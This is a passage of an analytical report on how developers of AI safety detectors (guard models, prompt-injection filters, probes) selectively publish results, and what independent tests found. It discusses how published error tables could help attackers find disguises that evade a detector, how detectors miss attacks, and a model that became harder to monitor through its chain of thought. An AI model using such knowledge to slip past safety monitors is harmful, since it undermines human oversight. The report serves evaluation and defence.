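A developer might instead publish every result above a fixed bar, such as 90%, and drop the rest. This kind of selection, which statisticians call truncation, does more damage. Di Tillio and colleagues found that it harms the reader when the noise is normally distributed. In the same example, detectors with true averages of 80% and 85% would have published results averaging about 94% and 95%, shrinking a real difference of five points to about one.

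### What is different about detectors

The assumption that buyers agree on which results are better holds better for apples than for detectors. Detector developers are not all expected to run the same test. There are so many public test sets, harm categories and languages that every developer leaves most of them unreported. A buyer who assumed the worst about every missing result would have to reject every detector on the market. A missing result is therefore a useful warning only where outsiders expect a particular figure, such as a false-alarm rate, and some developers report it.

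The players in the experiment lacked feedback, and buyers also get little of it. Users can complain about a false alarm, but a harmful prompt that the detector misses looks like an ordinary one in the logs, and the operator may learn of it only after someone is harmed. In the earlier example of a million prompts, 50 of the 989,060 prompts that the detector passed were harmful. An operator who checked 1,000 of the passed prompts at random would have about a 5% chance of finding even one harmful prompt.

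Grossman proposed warranties as a remedy for products whose quality buyers can't check. A buyer can't inspect how well a factory built a car but can see it break down, so a warranty against breakdowns can stand in for a statement about quality. A detector's developer could likewise promise to compensate customers for missed attacks. This remedy is weaker for detectors, because customers can only claim for the misses they discover, and the number of misses also depends on how hard attackers try, which the developer doesn't control.

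Developers may also withhold unfavourable results because competitors can use them. A competitor could quote Llama Guard 4's 43% detection rate outside English in an advertisement, next to its own result from an easier test. The competitor loses nothing by withholding its own unfavourable results, so the more candid developer may look worse even if its detector is better. Breaking results down by harm type makes this easier, because competitors can quote the weakest category.

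Fear of liability can discourage or encourage publication. If a developer publishes a detection rate of 55% for self-harm prompts and a user later dies, a lawyer could use the figure to show that the developer knew about the weakness. A court might be even harsher towards a developer that knew and said nothing. A developer faces both risks only once it has the result, so it may prefer not to run the test, although a court could fault it for that too. In Dye's model, if the share of developers that test fell from 95% to 70%, the cut-off below which they withhold results would rise from 0.18 to 0.35, and developers that had tested for other reasons would find it easier to stay silent.

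### Good reasons to withhold results

The most common objection to full publication is security. Publishing the harmful prompts that a detector missed would give attackers text that already evades it. Developers have a strong case for withholding those prompts, at least until they have fixed the weakness.

The case for withholding error rates is weaker and depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose attackers can disguise a request in nine ways, the detector misses one of them, and the operator closes an account after three flags. Without a table of error rates, an attacker has a one in three chance of finding the disguise that works before losing the account. With the table, the attacker finds it on the first try. But an attacker who can open three accounts will find it even without the table. Anyone who downloads an open detector, such as Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard, can try as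 many disguises as they like without an account, so withholding its error rates protects very little.

Google DeepMind built its probes to protect Gemini, which outsiders can't download, so it had a stronger security reason than most developers to withhold unfavourable results. Kramár and colleagues still published the probes' error rates for each kind of input, including the highest, so they evidently judged the risk acceptable.

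Security is also a poor reason for withholding false-alarm rates. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a detector flags 2% of ordinary chemistry homework, but a school considering buying it would want to know. The same is true of sample sizes, confidence intervals and the rule for setting the threshold.

Test data may be dangerous or private. Testing whether a detector recognises requests for help with biological weapons requires realistic requests, and perhaps realistic answers. A test on real traffic contains users' conversations. Developers also have reason to keep test prompts out of other companies' training data. These are good reasons to keep the prompts private, but a developer can still publish the error rates, the number of prompts and a description of their sources, although outsiders then have to take the figures on trust.

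Results under one policy can also mislead customers who follow another, as the conflicting figures for Llama Guard 4 showed. That can be a fair reason to leave out a poor result, but a developer that does so should also leave out good results from tests with the same problem, or publish both and state which policy each test followed.

Finally, a poor result may be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) used the change log of its GPT-6 Astra system card to correct the figures it had published for HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A developer that sees an unexpectedly low detection rate is right to check for such errors before publishing. But developers may check disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones. They would then remove errors that lower the detection rate and miss errors that raise it, even if everybody acted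 honestly.

### Partial remedies

A developer could show its full results to customers under a confidentiality agreement. This would keep the detector's weak categories out of rivals' advertisements and let a counselling service find out how it handles self-harm before buying it. But attackers and rivals can become customers too. Small customers may lack the bargaining power to get the results, and those who do get them can't discuss them with each other. The buyer still can't verify that the developer has handed over everything, which is the assumption Milgrom called extreme.

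Giving results to an independent tester solves more of the problem, because the tester can examine hazardous prompts and individual misses in private and publish only the error rates. But if the tester only summarises results the developer selected, the summary will be as selective as the developer's own. The tester has to choose the tests, or at least run them, and its independence also depends on who pays it.

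Developers could also delay publication until they have fixed a weakness, as software companies often do with security flaws. This works well for a specific flaw that a new version can remove, but less well for a general weakness, such as poor detection in Hindi, which may take years to fix. If developers alone decide when a weakness counts as fixed, they may never publish, so they need to set a publication date in advance.

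Even with these remedies, the public would not know how many tests the developer ran. A developer could announce that number without revealing any misses, and readers could then correct a figure that was the best of ten results. It could also list its planned tests before running them, as medical researchers do in trial registers. Readers could then see which tests had no published result, and a developer with a poor result could no longer claim that it had never planned the test. It could still claim that it had cancelled the test, and it could run trial versions in private before listing anything.

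### Bad news that developers do publish

Developers sometimes publish results that make them look worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company published on the day it began releasing the model, lists the seven most important points about the safety of the launch. The fifth is that Astra is less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. OpenAI uses such monitors itself, so it was reporting a weakness in one of its own safeguards. The overview gives no figure for the decrease, but the longer system card, which Gizmodo quoted, calls it "substantial".

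It is hard to say how voluntary this disclosure was. Fortune (2026) reported on the same day that press reports about Astra's architecture had already alarmed several AI safety experts, who feared it would set a precedent for models whose reasoning humans can't follow. OpenAI researchers had also co-written a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but fragile. According to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, the ability to observe a model's behaviour is critical under some regulatory regimes. Outsiders therefore had good reason to expect that OpenAI had measured monitorability, and would probably have taken silence as a bad sign. Grossman's argument works under these conditions. OpenAI might well have disclosed the decrease without this pressure, but this episode doesn't show whether it would have.

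OpenAI has also published commercially unwelcome news, writing in its account of the preparations for Astra that it had paused a large training run while it put new safety and security requirements in place, and that it was still holding back some smaller runs. Among detector developers, Meta, the Qwen Team and ZJU-Safety each published some of their own weak results. All three released their detectors openly, so an outsider could have found these weaknesses with modest effort. Leaving them out would have gained the developers little, and reporting some poor results may make the good ones more believable.

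These examples show that developers publish some unfavourable results, but not how many they withhold, because outsiders see only what developers choose to publish. Dye's model also predicts that developers will publish many unfavourable results. If 70% of developers have tested, buyers value one that publishes nothing at 0.35. A developer with a result of 0.4, which is clearly below average, therefore does better to publish it, and only results below 0.35 stay hidden.

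## What independent tests of AI safety detectors have found

Anyone who can run a detector can test it and publish the results, even if the developer would not have. Several groups have done so since 2024, and most measured error rates far higher than developers advertise. Such a gap may mean that the developer published only its best results, or that the tester used harder prompts, defined harm differently or ran the detector with the wrong settings.

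### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten openly released guard models on 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggested that developers may have trained their detectors on the public prompts, but acknowledged that the data can't prove it. The funder is unclear because the acknowledgements thank "[Institution]", an unfilled placeholder, for computing resources.

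With 145 prompts, 33.8% is 49 correct verdicts, and the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. Chance can't explain a gap of 57 points. However, the two sets differ in more than their age. By the study's totals, the public set had 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new set had 135 harmful and 10 harmless. (The rows of the table that describes the data add up to 1,545 prompts, so one of them must be wrong.) The published figures are accuracies, which mix both kinds of prompt. For $H$ harmful and $B$ harmless prompts,

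$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{H \times \text{detection rate} + B \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}{H + B}$$

A detector that flags very little gets a decent accuracy on the public set, because it correctly passes the 500 harmless prompts, but a very low accuracy on the new set, which has only ten. Young also gives each detector's overall false-alarm rate, so a reader can calculate the detection rate from the accuracy. The estimates below assume that this false-alarm rate applied to both sets. Because the new set has so few harmless prompts, this assumption can shift its estimated detection rates by at most 7 points.

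| | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated detection rate, public | Estimated detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Llama Guard 3 appears to lose 26 points on new prompts, but nearly all of that gap comes from the missing harmless prompts. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. For Qwen3Guard, correcting for the missing prompts makes the gap slightly larger.

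The labels explain some of what remains. Young's "harmful" prompts include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, a toxicology student's question about the symptoms of common poisons, and a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. At least six of the 17 examples that Young printed from the new set would strike most people as harmless. A guard model that passes them is following its own policy correctly. Young reports that the people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, but this only means they applied the same definition of "harmful", which Qwen3Guard's developer may not share.

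Mislabelled prompts probably explain a good part of the drop, but not all of it. Qwen3Guard flagged about 40 of the 135 new prompts labelled harmful. If it had caught 91% of the harmful prompts, as it did in the public set, only about 44 could have been harmful by its policy. The other 91, two-thirds of the set, would have to be mislabelled, and the printed examples suggest a smaller share.

Qwen3Guard's third verdict, "controversial", may explain more. Young's description of the program that read the verdicts mentions "safe" and "unsafe" but not "controversial". If the program counted that verdict as a pass, Qwen3Guard's score would have fallen most on borderline prompts, which make up much of the new set.

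Training on the public prompts could still explain part of the drop. The three detectors that did best on the public set dropped the most on the new one, which is what memorisation would produce. But the public prompts are also blunter, so they might be easier even for a detector that had never seen either set. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to write new prompts as blunt as the public ones.

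Some of the other detectors probably ran with the wrong settings. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 sometimes answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of giving a verdict. A guard model might do this if it received text in a format it wasn't trained on, though it could also be a new and dangerous failure, as Young presents it. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on which developer's prompt format Young used.

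Granite Guardian 3.2 flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and passed 12.5%, which leaves 37.6% unaccounted for. The testing program probably couldn't read the detector's answers to those prompts and counted them as errors. Yet Young names this detector as the best at handling new prompts, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. These results are weak evidence of how it would perform if set up properly.

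### Commercial products against a plain question

CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit, tested whether the specialised detectors that companies buy work better than a general-purpose language model. Its evaluation, the Benchmark for the Evaluation of LLM Supervision Systems (BELLS), covered five products: Lakera Guard, Protect AI's LLM Guard, WhyLabs' LangKit, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Meta's Prompt Guard. CeSIA ran most of the tests in January and February 2025. For the baseline, it asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, with no further instructions.

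The test set had 990 plainly worded prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions of them disguised as jailbreaks. CeSIA combined three results into one score, which amounts to

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{4}D_{\text{plain}} + \tfrac{1}{4}D_{\text{disguised}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - F)$$

where $D$ is the detection rate on each kind of harmful prompt and $F$ is the false-alarm rate on plain harmless ones. Even the best specialised product scored below the general-purpose models. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plain requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction.

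For Prompt Guard, this isn't a sign that Meta exaggerated, because a plain question about a bomb contains no attempt to override a model's instructions. By CeSIA's formula, an injection filter that did its own job perfectly, catching every disguised prompt and raising no false alarms, would score only 0.75 because it would ignore the plain requests. A general-purpose model that caught 90% of both kinds with 5% false alarms would score 0.925. (A detector that flagged nothing would get 0.5.)

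CeSIA answered that a real service faces every kind of threat and needs a filter that can handle them all. This is good advice for a buyer planning to rely on one product. Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a fairer test of what developers claim, because Meta did build it to recognise harmful content. CeSIA tested it only on the plain prompts, and it did worse than every general-purpose model in the comparison.

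Some products flagged anything worded like a jailbreak, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. These false alarms cause operators few problems, because ordinary users don't ask for recipes that way. But they suggest that the products had learned to recognise familiar jailbreak wording rather than harmful requests, so the products may miss a harmful request worded in an unfamiliar way.

The comparison favoured the baseline in several ways. CeSIA also tried Llama models as classifiers, but left them out because they often failed to answer the question. CeSIA disclosed this, but a developer who dropped its own failures would face criticism, and a stricter output format might have solved the problem. CeSIA ran NeMo Guardrails, which passes the prompt to a language model of the customer's choice, on its default, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model than the others tested. A general-purpose model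 also costs more per prompt than a small filter and adds a delay. Outsiders can't fully check the results because CeSIA published only samples of its data, to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on it. The results are also more than a year and a half old, and Meta has since replaced the version of Prompt Guard that was current at the time.

### False alarms on harmless security text

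Injection filters can also have the opposite problem of flagging people who only want to talk about security. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measures this with 1,472 harmless prompts about topics such as system prompts and software vulnerabilities. Of these, 872 came from public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, and the other 600 were written to resemble attacks as closely as possible. Both researchers work at Kookmin University in Seoul, and Korean government grants paid for the study.

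| Detector | F1, main test set | False alarms, public security text | False alarms, written for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 90.4% | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI (deepset) | 80.4% | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 53.9% | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 56.9% | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Shire and Kim's own detector | 98.8% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

The study's main result is that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 can flag a third of harmless security questions. Shire and Kim trained that detector (last row) themselves, so the result is a warning about how people build and test detectors, not a finding about any product. The four detectors that customers can download had false-alarm rates of 8.3% to 82.5% on the public security text. For comparison, a crude list of suspicious phrases flagged 22.9% of all the harmless prompts and caught only 3.5% of attacks.

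Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem of false alarms. In one training run of Shire and Kim's detector, 32.1% of the harmless security prompts scored 0.9 or more, which means the detector was wrong about them with high confidence. Across five runs, the lowest false-alarm rate it could reach on the public text while keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher averaged 22.6%. Adjusting its scores to be more accurate probabilities cut the expected calibration error from 1.1% to 0.5% but didn't change the false-alarm rate.

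A developer could publish a misleading figure in good faith, as an experiment by Shire and Kim shows. They added 419 harmless security prompts to the training data and retrained their detector. On the 600 prompts written for the test, which resembled the added ones, the false-alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the public text it went from 31.4% to 31.0%, a change well within the noise. A developer who wrote both the training and test examples could measure 0.1%, believe it had fixed the problem and publish the figure, while its customers still saw false alarms on nearly a third of such questions.

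Shire and Kim warn that these rates don't predict what an operator would see, because they chose prompts about security and most real traffic has nothing to do with it. The labels seem reliable, since two people who independently checked 200 of the prompts disagreed about only one, though both were members of the project.

The comparison is less fair to Meta's filter. Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 catches 97.5% of English attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, whereas Shire and Kim found that it caught 36.9% at its default threshold. Only 29% of the attacks in their collection were direct instructions to ignore earlier ones, which is roughly how Meta defines malicious prompts. The others included attempts to extract confidential text and false claims about the context. So the low detection rate may largely reflect Meta's narrower definition. Shire and Kim didn't try other thresholds for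 this filter because they said it gives no continuous score, but it must give one, since Meta publishes its AUROC.

### Guard models that are too sure of themselves

Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether guard models' confidence matches how often they are right, which none of the tests above did. The models they tested all had average calibration errors above 10% and tended to be overconfident, particularly on jailbreaks. Most of those models now have successors. The most useful recent figures come from *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), which measured 13 guard models on seven public test sets.

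| Guard model | Average calibration error | Error on its worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 23.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 29.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 65.4% |

These figures come from a paper in which Lek and colleagues present their own detector, LLaDA-Guard, which came first. LLaDA-Guard estimates how likely the text would be if it were safe and how likely if it were unsafe, then compares the two, whereas the other detectors predict a verdict. One of the researchers works at IBM, which makes Granite Guardian, but there is no sign that this helped the Granite models, one of which came fourth and the other last. The paper names no funder.

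LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average error but is the best calibrated on only one of the seven test sets. Its lead over Llama Guard 3 depends on a single set, BeaverTails, where Llama Guard 3's error was 26.6%. Without that set, Llama Guard 3 would average 6.7% and LLaDA-Guard 7.9%. Lek and colleagues printed the results for every set, so readers can see this, but the averages alone make the order look more settled than it is.

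Settings also affect this comparison. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats "controversial" as unsafe, because they considered it the better mode. Strict mode does much worse on ToxicChat, where they measured an F1 of 68.9 for Qwen3Guard and 77.6 for LLaDA-Guard. The Qwen Team had measured 82.8 for Qwen3Guard on the same test set in loose mode. Using that score instead would raise Qwen3Guard's average F1 over six test sets from 82.8 to 85.1, just above LLaDA-Guard's 84.9. The Qwen Team chose the mode separately for each test set in its own table, which favors Qwen3Guard, while Lek and colleagues, who developed a rival model, used strict mode throughout. Strict mode may also have worsened Qwen3Guard's calibration on sets with many borderline prompts.

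Despite these doubts, the results still show that most guard models are poorly calibrated. Of the 12 guard models that Lek and colleagues didn't build, 11 had an average calibration error above 10%, and all 12 had an error above 20% on at least one test set. An operator who treats a guard model's "90% confident" as a 90% chance of being right will often be wrong. It is harder to say whether calibration has improved since 2024, because the two studies used different test sets.

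### Two cases from AI-text detection

Detectors that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text are closely related to safety detectors, and their developers make similar claims. These claims are easier to check because whoever assembles the test knows who wrote each passage, so developers and testers can't disagree about the labels as they do about harm.

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a case against Workado for advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the Commission, independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text, which is little better than guessing if half the texts were written by AI. Workado had told customers that it developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the Commission alleged that the underlying model had been trained to work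 only on academic writing. If so, the 98% figure might have been about right for academic texts, and the deception was in advertising it for other kinds of text. Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. The final order, issued in August 2025, forbids the company from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

Another test from the same year had very different results. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. They used 1,992 passages by human writers, from news articles to restaurant reviews, and counterparts written by several language models. On passages of medium length or longer, one commercial detector, Pangram, almost never flagged human text as AI or missed AI text. It was also the only detector that could keep false alarms to 0.5% without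 missing much of the AI text. The open-source detector did far worse.

So an outside test can support a developer's claim of high accuracy, but this one has limits. Even if a detector made no false alarms on 1,992 human passages, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, which would mean 150 wrongly accused students for every 100,000 honest essays. Each passage was also written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, whereas many real texts mix the two.

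### How much of this is selective reporting

A developer reports selectively if it knows of a worse result and leaves it out. An outsider's test can't establish this alone, because it measures the detector's performance, not what the developer knew. But it can show whether the published figures are accurate, and here the evidence favours the developers. Lek and colleagues, competitors of the Qwen Team, ran the largest Qwen3Guard on ToxicChat in strict mode and got an F1 of 68.87. The Qwen Team had published 68.9 for the same data and setting.

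The large gaps between published and independent results appeared when testers changed something about the test. BELLS mainly changed the definition of what the detector should catch, as did Shire and Kim's test of Meta's injection filter. Young's study changed the prompts, the labels, the balance of harmful and harmless examples and probably some of the settings at the same time. These gaps are good evidence that published figures don't carry over to other prompts, but they do little to show that anybody concealed anything.

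The missing false-alarm rates look more suspicious. The Qwen Team published none for Qwen3Guard. Lek and colleagues found that its strict mode flagged 19.8% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a mosquito. Meta did publish false-alarm rates for Llama Guard 4, which flagged 6.8% of the same questions. Only the developer of the better-performing detector published its rates, which is consistent with selective reporting. But two developers are too few to establish a pattern, Qwen3Guard's loose mode would probably have raised fewer false alarms, and the Qwen Team may never have run such a test.

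Workado comes closest to a proven case of a misleading claim. The company applied an accuracy figure for one kind of text to all kinds. The Commission could also make allegations about what the detector's training had covered. A regulator can demand a company's internal records, including unpublished results, while academic testers can run only what the developer allows.

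## What an outsider needs to re-run a test

What a tester needs from a developer depends on the claim being checked. A tester can repeat the developer's test exactly or run the same detector on new data, and buyers can also try it on their own traffic. These tests check different claims, so a detector may pass one and fail another.

### Old data, new data and a buyer's own traffic

To check whether a developer reported its measurement correctly, an outsider can repeat the test exactly, with the same detector version, prompts, labels and threshold. Lek and colleagues came close to this when they confirmed Qwen3Guard's published F1 on ToxicChat. A mismatch would have pointed to an error or an undisclosed setting. But an exact repeat can't expose selective reporting, because the best of ten results is as repeatable as the worst. It also can't show whether the developer trained the detector on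 the test prompts, because that training would raise the repeated score too.

A test on new data checks whether the reported figure holds for prompts that the developer didn't choose. If the tester collects the new prompts the same way and labels them by the same policy, a large drop suggests the detector memorised the old prompts or the developer fitted the threshold to them. If the tester instead changes the kind of prompt or the definition of harm, as Young and CeSIA did, a drop shows that the figure doesn't apply under the new conditions, but it may still be correct for the original ones.

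A buyer mostly wants to know how a detector will perform on the buyer's own users. Real traffic is good for measuring false alarms. Suppose a buyer runs 100,000 user prompts through a detector and reads only the 1,000 that it flags. If 950 of those are harmless, the false-alarm rate is about 0.95%, because nearly all of the 100,000 were harmless. The detection rate is much harder to measure this way, because any harmful prompts the detector missed are among the 99,000 that the buyer didn't read. Lakera therefore tells customers of its detection service, in its guide *Baselining Performance Metrics*, to assemble a labelled set that includes known attacks. Measuring the detection rate on that set is a test on new data, and it raises the same doubts about whether the chosen attacks resemble real ones.

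### A released detector without its threshold

Tehabsim and colleagues tried to re-run MTK, an openly released jailbreak detector that reads a language model's internal states. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. At each layer of the language model (one stage of its processing), it sorts the references by their distance from the prompt and takes the average rank of the $k$ nearest harmless ones. If $m_j$ malicious references are closer than the $j$-th nearest harmless one, its rank is $j + m_j$, and the average is

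$$r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(j + m_j) = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

With $k = 3$ and 0, 1 and 1 malicious references ahead, the ranks are 1, 3 and 4, which average 2.67. A second algorithm combines the layers' averages into a single score for how unusual the prompt is. Changing the references can therefore change the score for the same prompt.

Using the released code and settings, Tehabsim and colleagues reproduced the score of every prompt and the AUROC for every family of attacks. They couldn't reproduce the detection rates exactly, because the release didn't include the procedure for setting the threshold. They set two thresholds of their own, each meant to give a false alarm rate of 5%. One was based on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and the other on about 1,000 harmless prompts typed by real users, from ToxicChat. They then measured false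 alarms on 500 other ToxicChat prompts.

| Language model | False alarms, Dolly threshold | False alarms, ToxicChat threshold | Average detection, ToxicChat threshold | Worst and best attack family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 3.4%, 96.3% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% | 0.2%, 95.6% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% | 10.8%, 100% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% | 2.6%, 92.2% |

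When its threshold was set using Dolly prompts, MTK raised two to five times as many false alarms as intended. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a false alarm rate of up to about 9%, but not rates this high. A ToxicChat sample of the same size gave fewer false alarms, so the small sample wasn't the cause. MTK's reference bank includes other Dolly prompts, which may be why the Dolly calibration prompts got low scores and produced a threshold that was too low for real users.

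Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought the false-alarm rate close to 5%, but MTK then caught far fewer attacks. Average detection over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. With a false-alarm target of 1%, average detection was between 12.5% and 36.9% on the four models.

The missing procedure matters because whether the published figures hold up depends on which of the two thresholds is used. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, MTK's developers reported a detection rate of 95%. Tehabsim and colleagues got 92.9% with the Dolly threshold and 42.9% with the ToxicChat one. This comparison used only 42 prompts, but it suggests that the developers' threshold worked more like the Dolly one, which flagged nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. The developers wrote that they had calibrated on part of their validation data, but without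 the code, nobody else can tell what false-alarm rate came with the 95%.

#### Seeds and reference prompts

The release did include the random seeds, the numbers that fix which references and test prompts the program draws. Tehabsim and colleagues tried about 50 seeds for each language model. The released seed ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. If the developers had picked seeds without looking at results, this would happen about once in three million times. They probably tried many seeds and kept the best, although Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about the reason. The choice of seed raised the average AUROC only slightly, but it could greatly change the result for a single family. On Mistral, MTK caught every prompt in the SAA family with the released seed, while the median across 50 seeds was 30.3%.

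Tehabsim and colleagues then kept the test prompts fixed and changed only the references. They replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts resembling SAA, none of them from the test, and reset the threshold each time. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. When they used ordinary malicious prompts as replacements, as a control, SAA detection on Llama-3 stayed at 0.2%.

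A developer who knew which attacks a test contained could score 100% on one attack family by adding similar references, without improving the detector in general. An outsider would need the references to discover this.

The results for three other detectors that read internal states were similar. With thresholds set on real users' prompts, 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and language model caught less than a fifth of the attacks in at least one family where their AUROC was 0.85 or higher. But these are research detectors on older language models, and Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt two of the detectors, so the results may understate what the original developers could achieve. ToxicChat is also only a stand-in for any particular service's traffic.

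### What the developer has to provide

MTK's developers released more than most, and one missing procedure still prevented an exact repeat. For a full re-run, a tester needs:

- A fixed version of the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues named the exact snapshot of MTK's code that they used. With a hosted service, the tester depends on the developer to identify the model. Lakera's service will return its model version on request, according to *Lakera Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation.
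- Raw scores as well as verdicts.
- The code that sets the threshold, and the harmless prompts that the developer ran it on.
- The reference data, for detectors that use any, with the random seed.
- The labelling rules, with enough examples for a stranger to apply them. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 model outputs that an automated judge had called harmful, only three contained harm that somebody could act on.
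- Test prompts that the developer hasn't seen.
- Permission to publish the result, whatever it is.

The tester has to supply the unseen prompts, but nobody else can check their labels if the prompts stay secret. Readers could question Young's labels only because he printed examples. A tester can limit the problem by publishing a random tenth of the prompts and letting a second laboratory inspect the rest. Before testing, it can also publish a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone edits the prompt file) to prove later that it didn't drop inconvenient prompts.

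When the developer hosts the detector, it receives every prompt the tester sends, so after one full test it could have a copy of the whole hidden test set. The tester can write new prompts for each round or ask the developer to promise not to keep the ones it receives.

### Verdicts, scores or weights

The requirements also depend on how much access the tester has to the detector. The most limited access is a service that returns only verdicts. Some services also return scores, and an open release includes the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run it on their own computers.

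| | Verdicts | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates at the developer's threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the threshold is known |
| AUROC and error rates at other thresholds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Probability calibration | No | If scores are meant as probabilities | If scores are meant as probabilities |
| New threshold for the tester's own traffic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test prompts stay private | No | No | Yes |
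| Same test possible after an update | If the old version stays online | If the old version stays online | Yes |
| Replacing references or other parts | No | No | Yes, with the reference data |

A tester who sees only a detector's verdicts, not its scores, can check the claimed detection rate and false-alarm rate, which cover much of what developers advertise, but can't diagnose a poor result. If the detector misses half the attacks, the tester can't tell whether a lower threshold would have caught them or whether the detector scores attacks no higher than harmless requests.

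Detectors with several grades fall in between. *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, another page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, covers the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. Mozilla.ai's software converts its three verdicts into scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, so there are only two useful thresholds. Because the weights are public, a determined tester could bypass this software and read the model's numerical outputs directly.

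Having the weights is less useful for probes. An outsider with Google DeepMind's probes couldn't run them without Gemini's internal states, which only Google has. Google could offer a service that returns the probe's score for each prompt, which would let outsiders run every test in the middle column.

### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a developer claims a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. A tester runs $n$ harmless prompts and sees no false alarm. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be $0.999^n$. To support the claim at 95% confidence, the tester needs that chance to be at most 5%:

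$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

A single false alarm would raise the requirement to about 4,740 prompts. Good detectors would also often fail the smaller test of 2,995 prompts. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half of what its developer claims, would complete that test without a false alarm only 22% of the time.

Many public test sets are much too small to confirm a low false-alarm rate. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists 250 safe prompts in XSTest. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 1.2%, so even that result wouldn't support a claimed rate of 1%.

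Measuring the rate takes more prompts than showing that it is below a limit. By the usual approximation, the 95% margin of error for a small rate $p$ is about $2\sqrt{p/n}$. If the tester wants that margin to be a fraction $r$ of the rate itself, then

$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}$$

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) uses this rule to plan tests. A tester needs about 16,000 harmless prompts to learn that a false-positive rate is between 0.05% and 0.15%, and about 64,000 to narrow it to between 0.075% and 0.125%.

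Detection rates need fewer prompts because testers seldom want such fine distinctions. To estimate a detection rate of about 95% to within 2 points either way, a tester needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{0.02^2} \approx 457$$

harmful prompts. But that is for one overall figure. A tester who wanted the same precision for each of the thirteen harm categories in OpenAI's moderation service would need 5,941. Tehabsim and colleagues had only 19 prompts for one of their attack families. MTK caught 14 of them on Llama-2, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 88%.

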